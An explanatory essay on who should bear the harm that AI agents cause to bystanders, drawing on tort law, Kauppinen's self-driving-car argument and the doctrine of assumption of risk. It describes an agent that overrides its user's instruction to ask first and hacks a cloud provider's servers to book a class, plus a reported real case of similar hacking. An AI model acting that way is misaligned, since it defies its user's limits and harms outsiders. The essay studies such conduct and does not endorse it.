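# Should the user of an AI agent bear the risks it creates for other people?

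## What is being divided, and among whom

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions, such as sending messages, buying things, booking travel and changing files, with little step-by-step direction. Its user is the person or firm that gives it its task and for whom it acts. Because agents act directly on accounts, booking systems and computers, some of their mistakes hurt people who neither use the agent nor agreed to its use. There is no settled answer to who must bear those losses.

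Views on whether existing law can deal with harm from AI differ from country to country. In the United States, the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts think American law may not cover agents that go rogue, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, found that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty lawyers, academics and officials. Most of them thought existing law could handle many cases, according to IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), but they left open who should bear the loss when everyone took the relevant precautions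 and the agent still did harm in a way nobody expected.

### The agent and the people around it

An agent can act without a person first reading its output and deciding what to do. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares two requests. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and chooses whether to send it. Someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight for next week's conference may do nothing more, because the agent searches several airlines, compares prices, enters the payment details and completes the booking. The agent's chain from instruction to result is longer, and it branches. If it ends in harm, the user may not have chosen the path that led there, and the company that built the agent may not have foreseen it.

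Several companies can be involved in providing one agent. The developer builds the model or the agent itself. The deployer configures an agent and offers it to others, or runs it in its own operations. IMDA's group used a longer list that separates the firms supplying the model, the tools, the building platform and the finished system, though one firm can fill several of these roles. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025), an economic analysis of the law, treats everyone upstream of the deployer as a single "developer". This simplification matters little when the question is how to treat outsiders, rather than how the companies should divide losses among themselves.

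Two of these words have other meanings in law. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for people who use an AI system professionally, so a shop owner who has never configured anything may count as one. In agency law, an "agent" is a person whom someone else, the principal, has authorised to deal with third parties. The user of an AI agent is in roughly the same position as the principal, but the software is not a legal person, and nobody can make it pay.

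A bystander, or third party, is anyone who can be harmed by the agent's actions but neither uses the agent nor agreed to its use. Herbosch's examples are a patient whose doctor relies on an AI system to read a scan without the patient's knowledge, and a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. The doctor and the driver decided to rely on the system, but the patient and the cyclist had no say in that decision.

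### How the harm gets out

IMDA's group built much of its discussion around a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal-assistant agent and keeps her card details and other data in a document on a cloud provider's servers. She tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She later instructs it to sign her up for a popular class when sign-ups open at midnight. At midnight the provider's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that a break-in is a high-impact step on which it would normally consult her, but also that she is asleep and the class may soon be full. It hacks the provider's servers. The provider suffers more downtime and loses money, other customers' documents become public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in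 runaway AI* mentions a milder real case from Australia, in which an agent allegedly used hacking to get its user into a sold-out fitness class, displacing someone else.

Alice's goal was not dangerous. The harm reached other people because the agent could act on a system they also depended on, at an hour when nobody was watching.

Those people also had no way to bargain for protection. Alice has a contract with the company that provides her agent, and the two can use it to settle in advance who pays for what. Under the doctrine of privity, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the provider's other customers have no say in the terms of Alice's agent and cannot hold its maker to any promise of safety it gave her. Where no contract exists, negligence law often determines who bears unintended harm, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.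 *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) reports that work on value alignment, which aims to make models act on acceptable values, had also concentrated on the relationship between provider and user by 2025, with little attention to third parties.

The cloud provider's position is less clear than that of its customers. IMDA's group classed the provider as a third party, but asked whether a firm should take agent-specific precautions if agents regularly use its systems. The answer may depend on whether the firm knows about that use or wants it.

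### Avoidable harm and residual risk

Some harm from agents is avoidable. A developer could have tested the product better, or a user could have not given it access to a system it didn't need. Residual risk is the risk that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care, and "unavoidable harm" is the harm that results from it.

People could avoid nearly all of the harm that agents cause to others by checking everything an agent does, or by not using agents. Herbosch concludes that manually checking every output would work in theory but would remove much of the reason for having the agent. How much risk counts as residual therefore depends on how much precaution it is reasonable to demand, and that changes as the technology improves. Herbosch argues that an AI's results should be compared both with what people would achieve without it and with what AI could reasonably have achieved. On that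 view, an agent can make fewer mistakes than a human worker and still cause avoidable harm.

Societies accept residual risk in many other activities. In 1965 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote of a collective "Decision for Accidents", in which people allow cars and trucks on the roads knowing that a certain number of deaths will follow each year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts this argument and adds that even when a risk is justified, some injury becomes inevitable once the activity is large enough. AI agents fit this pattern, especially because people cannot perfectly monitor or control them, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out.

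### An invented example: the server at night

Another invented case, simpler than Alice's, isolates the residual part. A shop owner runs an online store on a server shared with other firms and uses an agent to install software updates at night. The developer tested the agent properly, the deployer configured it with care, and the owner followed the instructions. Even so, in 5% of installations a fault leaves the agent with two options and no time to ask anyone. Option A takes the owner's shop offline. Option B keeps the shop running, but the fault may then spread to another firm on the server, which has no relationship with the owner and does not know the agent exists.

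| | Who stands to lose | Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: shop goes offline | The owner | 100% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Option B: shop keeps running | The stranger | 10% | $30,000 | $3,000 |

The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so for option B it is 0.10 × $30,000 = $3,000. By that measure, option B is better by $1,000. An agent instructed to minimize total expected loss would always choose option B, even though it puts the risk on the only party that hasn't agreed to anything.

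Economic theories of tort offer a respectable argument for ignoring who gets the benefits and who bears the costs. Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, and these theories aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives the example of an activity that brings a benefit of $100 and an expected injury of $90. If the same person gets both, and can prevent the injury only by giving up the activity, stopping would be irrational. Economists apply the same standard when the benefit goes to one person and the injury to another, because they think rationality depends on expected costs and benefits "and not on their distribution".

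The server case is uncomfortable because of how it divides the gains and losses. When the agent takes option B, nine times out of ten nobody loses anything, the owner saves the $4,000 that option A would have cost, and the stranger never learns of the risk, but one time in ten the stranger loses $30,000.

### Directing a harm and paying for it

The example contains two decisions. The agent directs the harm when it picks option A or B, deciding before or during the event who will be hurt. The other decision is who pays for the harm, meaning who bears its cost afterwards, regardless of who was hurt. If the agent takes option B and the fault spreads, the stranger may bear the loss, or the owner, the deployer or an insurer may compensate the stranger. If the agent takes option A, the owner may bear the loss or recover it from the deployer, if their contract allows it. An owner who expected to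 reimburse strangers in full could even prefer option B, since it costs less on average.

The current encyclopedia entry divides tort law as a whole in a similar way, between how people may treat one another and "whose problem it is when things go wrong". The match is loose, because tort remedies normally go to people who have been wronged, and a stranger hurt by a justified choice may not have been. But the two questions need separate answers, because a promise to pay the stranger afterwards does not establish that the agent may put the risk on them, and a proof that option B was the right choice would not establish that the stranger should bear the loss.

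Whether someone must pay for harm depends largely on which of several legal rules applies. Under negligence, a person must pay for harm that results from their failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they must pay whether or not anyone was careless. The older encyclopedia entry uses messes to explain the appeal of each rule. If I make a mess on your property, I should clean it up, however hard I tried not to make it. But people going about their business will sometimes make messes in each other's lives, so perhaps all I can fairly demand of you is ordinary care. Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to blasting with dynamite and negligence to driving.

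The choice between these rules matters most for residual risk, which remains after everyone has taken reasonable care. Negligence leaves the resulting harm with the victim, so in the server example the stranger bears it unless choosing option B was itself careless. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties. Herbosch calls the rule that losses stay where they fall a deliberate policy choice, and rejects the view that the victim's loss is simply what happens when the law stays out of the matter. A reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional made the same point against the idea that outsiders should absorb the harm even when a developer was careless.

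Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another commits while acting on the first one's behalf, as an employer pays for an employee's. Applying this rule to AI agents does not settle whether the user is the employer. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, that derives strict liability from employers' liability and treats both the developer and the deployer as possible principals, the parties in the employer's position. Yao thinks that a user who sets only the goal often resembles the client of an independent contractor, who generally does not have to pay for harm that the contractor's methods cause.

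### Four possible bearers

The cost of a harm can end up in four places, and there is something to say for each.

- The user chose to hand the task to an agent and expects to gain from it, as the shop owner gains when the shop stays open.
- The developer or deployer can do most to make the agent safer, and Lior told Axios that leading AI labs are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host and deploy their models where those companies' choices contributed to the harm.
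- The bystander may be able to guard against the loss cheaply, for instance by keeping backups, and leaving the loss there saves the expense of shifting it, although Herbosch notes that people cannot take precautions against a system they do not know is present.
- A shared fund, such as compulsory insurance or a public scheme like the one that replaced negligence suits for personal injury in New Zealand, would spread the cost across a society that also shares in the benefits of agents.

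## Choosing a moral default: reasons for and against making the user bear the harm

Whoever writes an agent's rules needs a default for cases in which someone will be harmed whatever the agent does and nobody was careless. One option is that the user should bear the harm. Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, defends that default for people who ride in self-driving cars. He asks who the car should let be harmed when harm is unavoidable. Who should pay for the harm afterwards is a separate question, and some objections to his view are about payment.

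### How a person can lose the right not to be harmed

Kauppinen starts from a rule like the one in the server example, that when someone must be harmed, we should choose the option with the least expected harm. But he adds that many small losses should not outweigh one grave one. For example, a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars should choose the rock slide.

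He argues that this rule does not hold when one of the people at risk is morally liable to the harm. People are morally liable to a harm if they have lost the right not to suffer it through their own choices, so that letting them suffer it does not wrong them. They need not deserve the harm or be to blame for anything. In what follows, "liable" has only this moral sense, not the legal sense of having a duty to pay.

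Two of Kauppinen's invented cases show why it matters whether people choose to take a risk. In one, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver cannot brake in time and can avoid them only by swerving onto a footpath where a man is walking. Hitting the one man would minimise harm, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong, because the students' recklessness forced the driver to choose. In the other case, three marathon runners follow misleading signs off their route and jump a barrier into traffic, believing with good reason that the road is closed. They also cause the danger, but they could not have known about it, so Kauppinen thinks they keep their rights and the driver should swerve towards a single pedestrian.

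On Kauppinen's account, a person is at least minimally responsible for a risky situation if three conditions hold:

- The person was in a position to know that the action carried a non-negligible risk of creating such a situation.
- The person could have done something else without unreasonable cost to themselves or others.
- The person acted voluntarily.

Whether a risk is negligible depends on both how likely and how large the harm is, so even a tiny chance of a nuclear meltdown is not negligible. Kauppinen takes the condition about alternatives from the philosopher Helen Frowe. It would excuse the students if they were fleeing a terrorist attack.

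He then states two principles. The first is that people are liable to harm in an unavoidable accident if and only if they are at least minimally responsible for the situation and the risk can be shifted onto them. The second is that anyone who can shift a risk from a non-liable person to a liable one must normally do so, ideally in proportion to the degree of liability, and must not shift it the other way. "Normally" allows for exceptions, such as a parent who might not have to steer towards their own child.

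### The careful user

The students were reckless, but most users are not. Kauppinen therefore imagines Jerry, who keeps his self-driving car maintained and updated and has never hurt anyone with it. One day freak circumstances send the car off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car's computer finds only two realistic paths. One hits Janey, the other takes Jerry into a ravine, and each carries a high risk of killing someone. Kauppinen argues in seven steps that the car should head for the ravine:

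1. Even a careful user is at least minimally responsible for choosing to do something that may foreseeably put non-liable people at risk of serious harm, as long as the alternatives were not unreasonably costly.
2. Anyone with that minimal responsibility is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So the careful user is liable, to a low degree, if the foreseeable risk comes about.
4. Someone sunbathing in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
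5. If harm must fall on a liable or a non-liable person, a third party who can direct it must direct it to the liable one, unless something else intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a special obligation.
6. The car's programmer is, and should be, a third party to both the user and the sunbather.
7. So the programmer must make sure that the car, by default, directs the risk or a larger share of it to the user.

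The phrase "a larger share" matters because Jerry's liability is low. Ideally he and Janey would split the harm, but the harm from a single crash can't be divided between them. Kauppinen suggests a lottery in which the car has perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's. Software could easily randomise like this in an emergency, though a human driver could not. An even lottery would treat the two as moral equals, and always choosing the ravine would treat Jerry much as if he had been reckless. The 4/5 figure is only an illustration, and Kauppinen offers no way to calculate the right odds from a degree of responsibility.

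To treat the students and the runners differently, a car would have to judge what they knew and intended, which he thinks present and near-future cars cannot do. He accepts that this is a reason to restrict such cars in crowded places, or to make human drivers take over there, even though the total number of accidents would probably rise. The argument about Jerry needs no such judgement, since anyone who rides in the car has chosen to use it. For the same reason, it is the part of his view that carries over most easily to AI agents, whose developers know in advance that there will be a user who has chosen to delegate.

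### The gamble behind the argument

Jerry is based on a driver in McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005). This driver, too, is careful and keeps his car in good order, but it goes out of control and will kill a pedestrian unless she blows it up. McMahan holds that the driver is liable to be killed in self-defence, although he is not at fault, because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. McMahan concedes that the pedestrian could also have avoided the collision by staying at home, and that the difference between her and the driver is "of comparatively slight moral significance". This difference decides the matter only because one of them must bear all the harm. If each could survive with a lesser injury, the pedestrian might have to accept hers rather than kill him.

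McMahan also gives two cases in which someone contributes to a harm without being liable for it. A man who presses "send" on a phone that a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because making a call is not the kind of act that puts others at risk. A murderer's mother is not liable either. She could have foreseen a very small chance that her child would kill, but having a child does not cause the child's later crimes in the right sort of way. McMahan does not try to say in general which causal connections qualify.

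Kauppinen supports the verdict about drivers by appealing to fairness. He draws on Jonathan Quong, who described the issue in 2012 as a kind of local distributive fairness. On Quong's view, if someone foreseeably creates a risk and the harm comes about, that person should bear it, provided it is still possible to affect who does. Kerah Gordon-Solmon, whom Kauppinen quotes, also finds something unfair in letting an innocent third party bear the full burden of one person's choices. Both ideas resemble Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is the outcome of a gamble that a person could have declined, such as buying shares. Brute luck is what happens without any such gamble, such as being in the path of a meteorite. Jerry has bad option luck if he goes into the ravine, whereas Janey has bad brute luck if the car hits her.

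In *Defensive Liability*, however, Burri (2021) reports that Quong's 2020 book drops the appeal to distributive justice and rejects the claim that a careful driver is liable to defensive harm. On his later account, people become liable only if they also treat others as lacking rights that people usually have, which a careful driver does not do. Burri doubts that people who acted permissibly, given their beliefs and evidence, can forfeit any protection. On that view the careful user would not be liable, but she acknowledges an unwelcome implication. If a regime deceives its soldiers so well that they justifiably believe a village of civilians is a terrorist camp, the soldiers are not liable, and peacekeepers may not kill them to save the village.

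Kauppinen's claim does not depend on McMahan's theory of self-defence, which he says he does not assume. He even suspects that a careful driver may not be liable to defensive harm. His claim is about a third party who must direct an accident one way or the other. But without support from self-defence, his argument rests entirely on the idea about fair gambles.

### Whether taking a gamble settles who bears the loss

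Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, argues that the principle that people should live with the results of their choices gives no reason to prefer a rule that burdens drivers. She compares two possible rules for a society with cars and public transport. One makes drivers absorb all the costs of driving. The other leaves the costs of careful driving where they fall, which makes walking a slightly worse gamble. If everyone knows the rule and has good options, people can take it into account when they choose, so both rules satisfy the principle equally.

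Her other complaint concerns people's circumstances. Suppose that the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, while the pedestrian loves to walk and does not even have a licence. If she can live as well as he does only by driving, it seems unfair to treat driving as a gamble that she was free to decline. Burri concludes that responsibility can help to justify placing the harm on the risk-taker only if:

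- people have substantively equal opportunities;
- they can reasonably avoid the risky activity;
- everyone knows that risk-takers are expected to absorb the harm;
- there are independent moral reasons for that rule;
- people differ enough in the risks they take that those risks do not simply cancel out.

She thinks that the real world does not generally meet these conditions.

This is a serious objection to the step from "responsible" to "liable". Kauppinen's best reply is an argument from T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who could have avoided creating a risk have weaker grounds for rejecting a principle that makes them bear the harm than people who couldn't. This is a reason to prefer one of Burri's two rules, but it doesn't help with the case of the disabled driver, because it too depends on a genuine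 opportunity to avoid the risk. Burri mentions another possible reason from economists, who argue that people who must bear the costs of a self-interested activity will pursue it to about the right extent.

The deployer of an AI agent can help meet one of her conditions by telling users before they start that they will bear certain losses, but it cannot give them equal opportunities. The default is therefore easier to justify to a shop owner who knew the rule and could have hired a technician than to a blind person who depends on an agent to manage their correspondence.

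### Reciprocal risks and shared benefits

Burri's condition about risks that cancel out has a long history in legal theory. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher 1972) describes a "paradigm of reciprocity", under which people owe compensation for harm that results from risks greater than those others impose on them, unless they have an excuse. Fletcher contrasted this with a "paradigm of reasonableness", which assigns liability by weighing costs and benefits, and argued that reciprocity better protects individual interests.

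Suppose two firms on the same server both use agents with similar powers to install software. Each exposes the other to about the same risk, so if one suffers a loss though no one was careless, it has no special claim on the other. But a firm that uses no agent is exposed to the risk and imposes none in return, so on Fletcher's view the shop owner would owe it compensation. As agents spread, more of these risks will be mutual and fewer victims will have this kind of claim. Having an agent is not enough to make the risks mutual, however, because one that only reads a calendar imposes far less risk than one that can change the server's software.

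Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to make this imbalance decisive. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far either party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. Kauppinen's conditions already include avoidability but not benefit, which usually counts against the user. The shop owner keeps the $4,000 when the shop stays open, and the neighbour gets none of it.

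Bystanders may still gain from the technology as a whole. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined that self-driving cars halve a yearly toll of 32,000 road deaths. They could do this by saving 20,000 people while killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived, an exchange Lin found troubling. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) reply that a safety measure is in a person's interest if it lowers that person's risk beforehand, even if the person is later among those harmed, and that seat belts are acceptable for the same reason.

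Their reply holds only if no identifiable group faces increased risk. People who don't use agents, but whose data sit on systems that other people's agents can reach, may be such a group. Even if everybody gains from agents overall, that is at least as good a reason for everybody to contribute to compensation as it is for the injured person to bear the loss.

### Sharing the cost among all users

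Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject holding the individual user of an autonomous car responsible for the accident itself. They argue that the user whose car crashes did the same as every other user and "was simply unlucky", so blaming that person would let luck make an enormous moral difference between people who behaved alike.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin are responding to Thomas Nagel's account of moral luck. Nagel holds that a careless driver who kills a child has far more to reproach himself for than an equally careless driver who meets no child, while a driver entirely without fault has nothing to reproach himself for, whatever happens. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that no driver is entirely without fault in this sense, because every driver knowingly takes some risk with other people's lives. Conduct runs along a continuum from perfectly right to outrageously wrong, and they think it would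 be absurd for luck to count for nothing at the perfectly right end but for a great deal one small step away.

They would instead hold users responsible only for taking the risk of using such a car, as every user does. All users would then share the cost of accidents involving up-to-date, well-maintained cars through a tax or compulsory insurance, which might depend partly on miles driven.

Kauppinen replies that bad luck can remove blame without removing liability, and that nobody was blaming Jerry. His reply succeeds for the question he asks, which is whom the car should harm when it must go one way or the other, because that physical harm cannot be divided among all users. Users can share the financial costs afterwards, so someone can accept both Kauppinen's rule for the car and the shared fund.

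In the server example, option B costs strangers an expected 0.05 × 0.10 × $30,000 = $150 per installation, averaged over all installations, including those without a fault. The fund could charge owners $150 per installation, plus its running costs, and pay strangers in full. If owners instead paid only for the harm their own installations caused, one installation in 200 would on average cost its owner $30,000 and the other 199 would cost nothing, although all the owners had taken the same risk. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* argues generally for reducing the role of undeserved luck in deciding liability and compensation. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend David McCarthy's related idea that a basic norm behind liability is to hold people liable for imposing risk, which would mean that all 200 owners owe something.

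The fund is also better than applying Kauppinen's lottery directly. Splitting the $30,000 loss in the same proportions would make the owner pay $24,000 and the stranger $6,000. Making the stranger bear a share had some justification in the park, where only Jerry or Janey could bear the harm. With the fund, other users who took the same gamble as the owner can pay the $6,000, so the stranger need not pay anything.

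The fund is harder to apply to agents than to cars. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin assume that each user of an autonomous car takes a highly comparable risk, but users of agents take very different risks. Some let an agent draft messages, while others give it a payment card and full control of a server. A flat levy would make cautious users subsidise the rest, so contributions would have to depend on what the agent can do and how often it does it, much as contributions for cars would depend on mileage.

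### Whether users may favour themselves

Even people who are liable to a harm might not be required to bring it on themselves. Many philosophers believe that people may give their own interests some extra weight, a permission called an agent-centred prerogative. Kauppinen applies this idea to Sherry, a careful driver whose ordinary car hurtles towards a sunbather. She can save him only by steering into a ravine, and Kauppinen leaves open whether she must. Perhaps she may let the car continue, but if it had been heading for the ravine, she would not have been permitted to steer it at the sunbather to save herself. A neutral outsider with a remote control would have to send her into the ravine rather than let the car hit the sunbather.

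Kauppinen argues that the programmer is in the outsider's position, and that choosing the car's settings does not give a user the same permission as Sherry. Sherry faces almost certain death, whereas someone who buys a self-driving car accepts only a tiny chance of dying to spare someone else. He thinks morality can reasonably require people to accept that risk. Users might be allowed to choose a setting that sacrifices them when it doesn't have to, but not one that guarantees their survival at a stranger's expense. He accepts that users could control settings where only minor harms are at stake.

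That exception is larger for agents than for cars, because many of the losses agents cause are small. The claim that the programmer is a neutral third party is also harder to defend for agents. People use an agent to act for them, often under a contract with the company that provides it. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai argue that computer scientists have given too little thought to loyalty and to relations with third parties, both central to the law of agency. A loyal agent that books the last seat on a flight puts its user ahead of other travellers, and few people would call that wrong.

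Loyalty has limits, though, and a bystander has not agreed to any contract that would extend them. If a flood threatens two shops, a caretaker hired by one owner may save that owner's stock first, but may not pump the water into the other shop. Option B in the server example looks more like pumping water into the other shop, because the fault can reach the neighbour only if the agent keeps its user's shop running. A developer's duties to its customer may therefore justify an agent in pursuing the customer's gains and dealing with the customer's problems first, without justifying it in moving those problems onto someone else.

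### Control, and the developer's own choice

Users can also object that they had no control over what went wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin give this objection weight against a duty to watch the road. They cite German figures of about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres driven, and doubt that an idle passenger could stay alert for an emergency even rarer than that. If users typically cannot intervene in time, publicly blaming them for inattention would be a kind of defamation. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin still support a duty to share the costs, because it doesn't accuse users of inattention.

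Kauppinen gives a different answer. Borrowing from Sven Nyholm, he compares users to supervisors or managers, who share responsibility for the people working under them without directing every act. His argument depends on the user's control over the decision to use the car. Someone who sets up an agent often controls more than that, including which accounts it can reach and how much it can spend. But they still don't choose its individual steps, and the supervisor comparison cannot make them answerable for every one.

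The developer also chose the risk, which makes it harder to explain why the user should bear the harm. The developer knows that its agent will sometimes fail, could restrict it or release it later, and acts voluntarily, so it seems to meet all three of Kauppinen's conditions for responsibility. This makes no practical difference in a car crash, because his principle applies only to those onto whom the risk can be shifted, and the developer is not in the car. But when the harm takes the form of a financial cost, it can be shifted onto the developer too, so Kauppinen's principles no longer pick out the user alone.

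McMahan's view also leaves room for developers to bear some of the responsibility. He holds risk-takers responsible for the consequences unless others contributed through risky activities of their own. He also thinks that an official whose specious legal arguments made torture possible can be liable to defensive harm, even though someone else does the torturing, so being several steps away from the harm does not by itself excuse a developer.

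How to divide the loss among those who chose the risk is much less clear. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers whether the owner of an agent, the person who triggered its act or the organisation that deployed it is responsible, and argues that under current designs responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit what car manufacturers owe, because heavy costs could hold back a technology that saves lives. They would not protect a company that knowingly sells a dangerous design to avoid the expense of fixing it, as in the Ford Pinto case. Their reason for leniency also depends on preventing road deaths, so it does not apply to the maker of an agent that books fitness classes.

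Kauppinen's argument compares the user with the bystander but does little to compare the user with the developer. It can show that Janey, the bystander, should not bear the harm when someone who chose the risk could bear it instead, but it gives no reason for Jerry, the user, to bear all of it.

### From a car crash to a message or a payment

The risks of using an AI agent are less well known than the risk of crashing a car. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and that its user can foresee only some of them, such as the steps that the task requires. Users can foresee more of an agent's behaviour as its typical failures become common knowledge.

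Burri doubts where responsibility leads, but she offers a useful test of foreseeability. An activity is foreseeably risky if people may do it only while observing certain duties of care, and they are responsible only for harm from the dangers those duties guard against. For example, a driver is not responsible if the sound of the passing car startles a heart patient and causes a heart attack, because drivers' duties of care are not meant to prevent that.

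For agents, the test separates cases that otherwise look alike. A user who lets an agent send messages should plainly guard against it writing to the wrong people or saying something false about someone. A user who lets it spend money should guard against it buying the wrong thing or charging the wrong account. Those harms fall within the gamble. Alice's case is different. She wanted a place in a popular class, and her agent broke into a cloud provider's servers. If ordinary users have no reason to expect a break-in, she is more like the man with the rigged phone than like Jerry. Once it is common knowledge that agents sometimes force their way past obstacles, users will have a duty to restrict them, and harm of this kind will count as part of the risk they took. Developers test the agents, so they will usually know this, and have that duty, sooner.

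The condition about reasonable alternatives is often more clearly met for agents than for cars. Alice could have set an alarm for midnight, and the shop owner could have paid a technician, whereas many people have no comparable substitute for driving. The condition fails for users who cannot manage without an agent, and it may fail when not using one would endanger other people. Kauppinen fully excuses a driver who alone can get a heart attack patient to hospital in time. McMahan is less sure that a good purpose removes liability, because he sees no principled line between an ambulance driver, a parent taking a child to the doctor and someone taking a sick dog to the vet. An agent that installs an urgent security update falls somewhere in this range of cases, since the update may protect the shop's customers and others who share the server as well as the shop.

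The biggest difference between the two cases is whether money can undo the harm. No payment would restore Janey's life, so who bears the harm depends entirely on where the car goes. If the stranger on the server can lose only money, and is certain to get all of it back promptly, the agent can take option B without leaving the stranger any poorer. The owner can then bear the cost by repaying the stranger, and the agent doesn't have to direct the harm at the owner's shop.

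Those conditions are hard to meet. *When Agents Act Unwatched* identified clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but the people affected rarely received notice, an identifier for the agent's action or a way to challenge it. A stranger who never learns that an agent caused the fault cannot ask anyone for $30,000. Even when someone does pay, the money may cover a provider's downtime, but it cannot make customers' published documents private again or make a recipient forget a message. Where compensation is unlikely or cannot undo the damage, the agent's case is again similar to the car's, and Kauppinen's default keeps most of its original force.

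It applies best when the two possible harms are of similar size, as they are for Jerry and Janey and, roughly, for the two firms on the server. A careful user's liability is low, and McMahan holds that the degree of a person's liability limits how much harm others may impose on that person. If the only way to spare a stranger an hour without email were to destroy the user's business, the user's slight extra responsibility would not justify doing so. The agent should let the stranger lose email for the hour, and the user should compensate the stranger.

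## Testing what consent changes in law: the doctrine of assumption of risk

Kauppinen's default rests on the idea that people who choose a risk have less to complain about when it turns out badly. Tort law has a similar idea in the doctrine of assumption of risk, a defence that bars or reduces the claim of an injured person who knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger. Courts developed the doctrine for disputes between two people, one of whom was hurt after agreeing to take a risk. It is an obvious argument against the user of an AI agent, who knew that it was an AI and used it anyway, but many of the hard cases about agents involve a third person.

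### What a defendant must prove

The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American case law called Restatements, set out the rule in *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965). Someone who voluntarily assumes the risk of harm from another person's negligent or reckless conduct cannot recover for that harm. The burden of proof is on the defendant. According to the law professor Amy Stein, in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the defendant must show four things about the injured person:

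- They knew the facts that made the situation dangerous.
- They knew that it was dangerous.
- They appreciated the nature and extent of the danger.
- They exposed themselves to it voluntarily.

Most courts apply a subjective test of knowledge, asking what the claimant understood, given their age and experience, rather than what a reasonable person would have. A vague sense that something could go wrong is not enough, but courts differ over how specific the knowledge has to be. In *Baker v. Chrysler Corp* (1976), a pedestrian argued before the California Court of Appeal that the design of a car's front end had made his injuries worse. The court held that, to assume the risk, he needed to know only that the car might hit him, not that its front was defective. Stein collects cases in which other courts have required knowledge of the defect itself.

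A person accepts a risk voluntarily only if they have a real choice. Courts have almost always found one in recreation, but they are more doubtful about work and everyday transport, and a split-second reaction may not count as a choice. Courts once required much less. *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (Simons, 2002) describes a worker who complained about an unsafe rack of hatchets and was told by his employer that he could use it or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell and injured him, and in 1900 a Massachusetts court held that he had accepted the risk.

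### Agreement, absence of duty and shared fault

People can accept a risk by agreement or by conduct. In an express assumption of risk, the two sides agree in advance that the defendant owes the claimant no legal duty, as the Illinois Courts explain in their notes on jury instructions. A waiver for a bungee jump is a typical example. Such an agreement may cover dangers the signer never thought of, though courts refuse to enforce some of these agreements.

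Courts infer an implied assumption of risk from what the claimant did. In its primary form, the defendant wins because they had no duty to prevent the danger, or had one and fulfilled it. In its secondary form, the defendant was careless, but the claimant knew about the resulting danger and went ahead.

Simons illustrates the difference with the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island on which riders tried to keep their balance. A man who fell and broke his kneecap sued and lost in 1929. He may have lost because he accepted the risk of falling, or because the owners were not careless in offering willing customers a ride on which people fell. If the padding had been inadequate and he had not known it, neither reason would have defeated his claim.

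For a long time, the explanation a court chose made little difference to the outcome, because a claimant's own carelessness also defeated the whole claim. Most American states then adopted comparative fault, which reduces a careless claimant's damages by their share of the blame. The Third Restatement (2000) rejects assumption of risk as a separate defence, and many courts now treat the secondary form as a kind of fault by the claimant. By Stein's count in 2022, eleven jurisdictions still kept the defence separate in all its forms, and only Massachusetts and Connecticut had abolished it completely.

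Suppose the agent in the server example takes option A, the shop goes offline, and the owner sues the deployer for the $4,000. American courts often reject tort claims for purely financial losses, so assume that this court allows the claim.

| Situation | What the owner recovers |
|---|---|
| The contract leaves such losses with the owner, and the court enforces it (express) | Nothing |
| The deployer took reasonable care (primary) | Nothing |
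| The deployer was careless, the owner knew of the danger and went ahead, and the state keeps the separate defence (secondary) | Nothing |
| The same facts in a state that compares fault, with 25% of the blame on the owner | $3,000 |
| The deployer was careless, and the owner neither knew of the danger nor acted carelessly | $4,000 |

Courts disagree about claimants who knowingly faced a danger created by someone else's carelessness but had a good reason to do so, such as a man who runs into a burning house to save a child.

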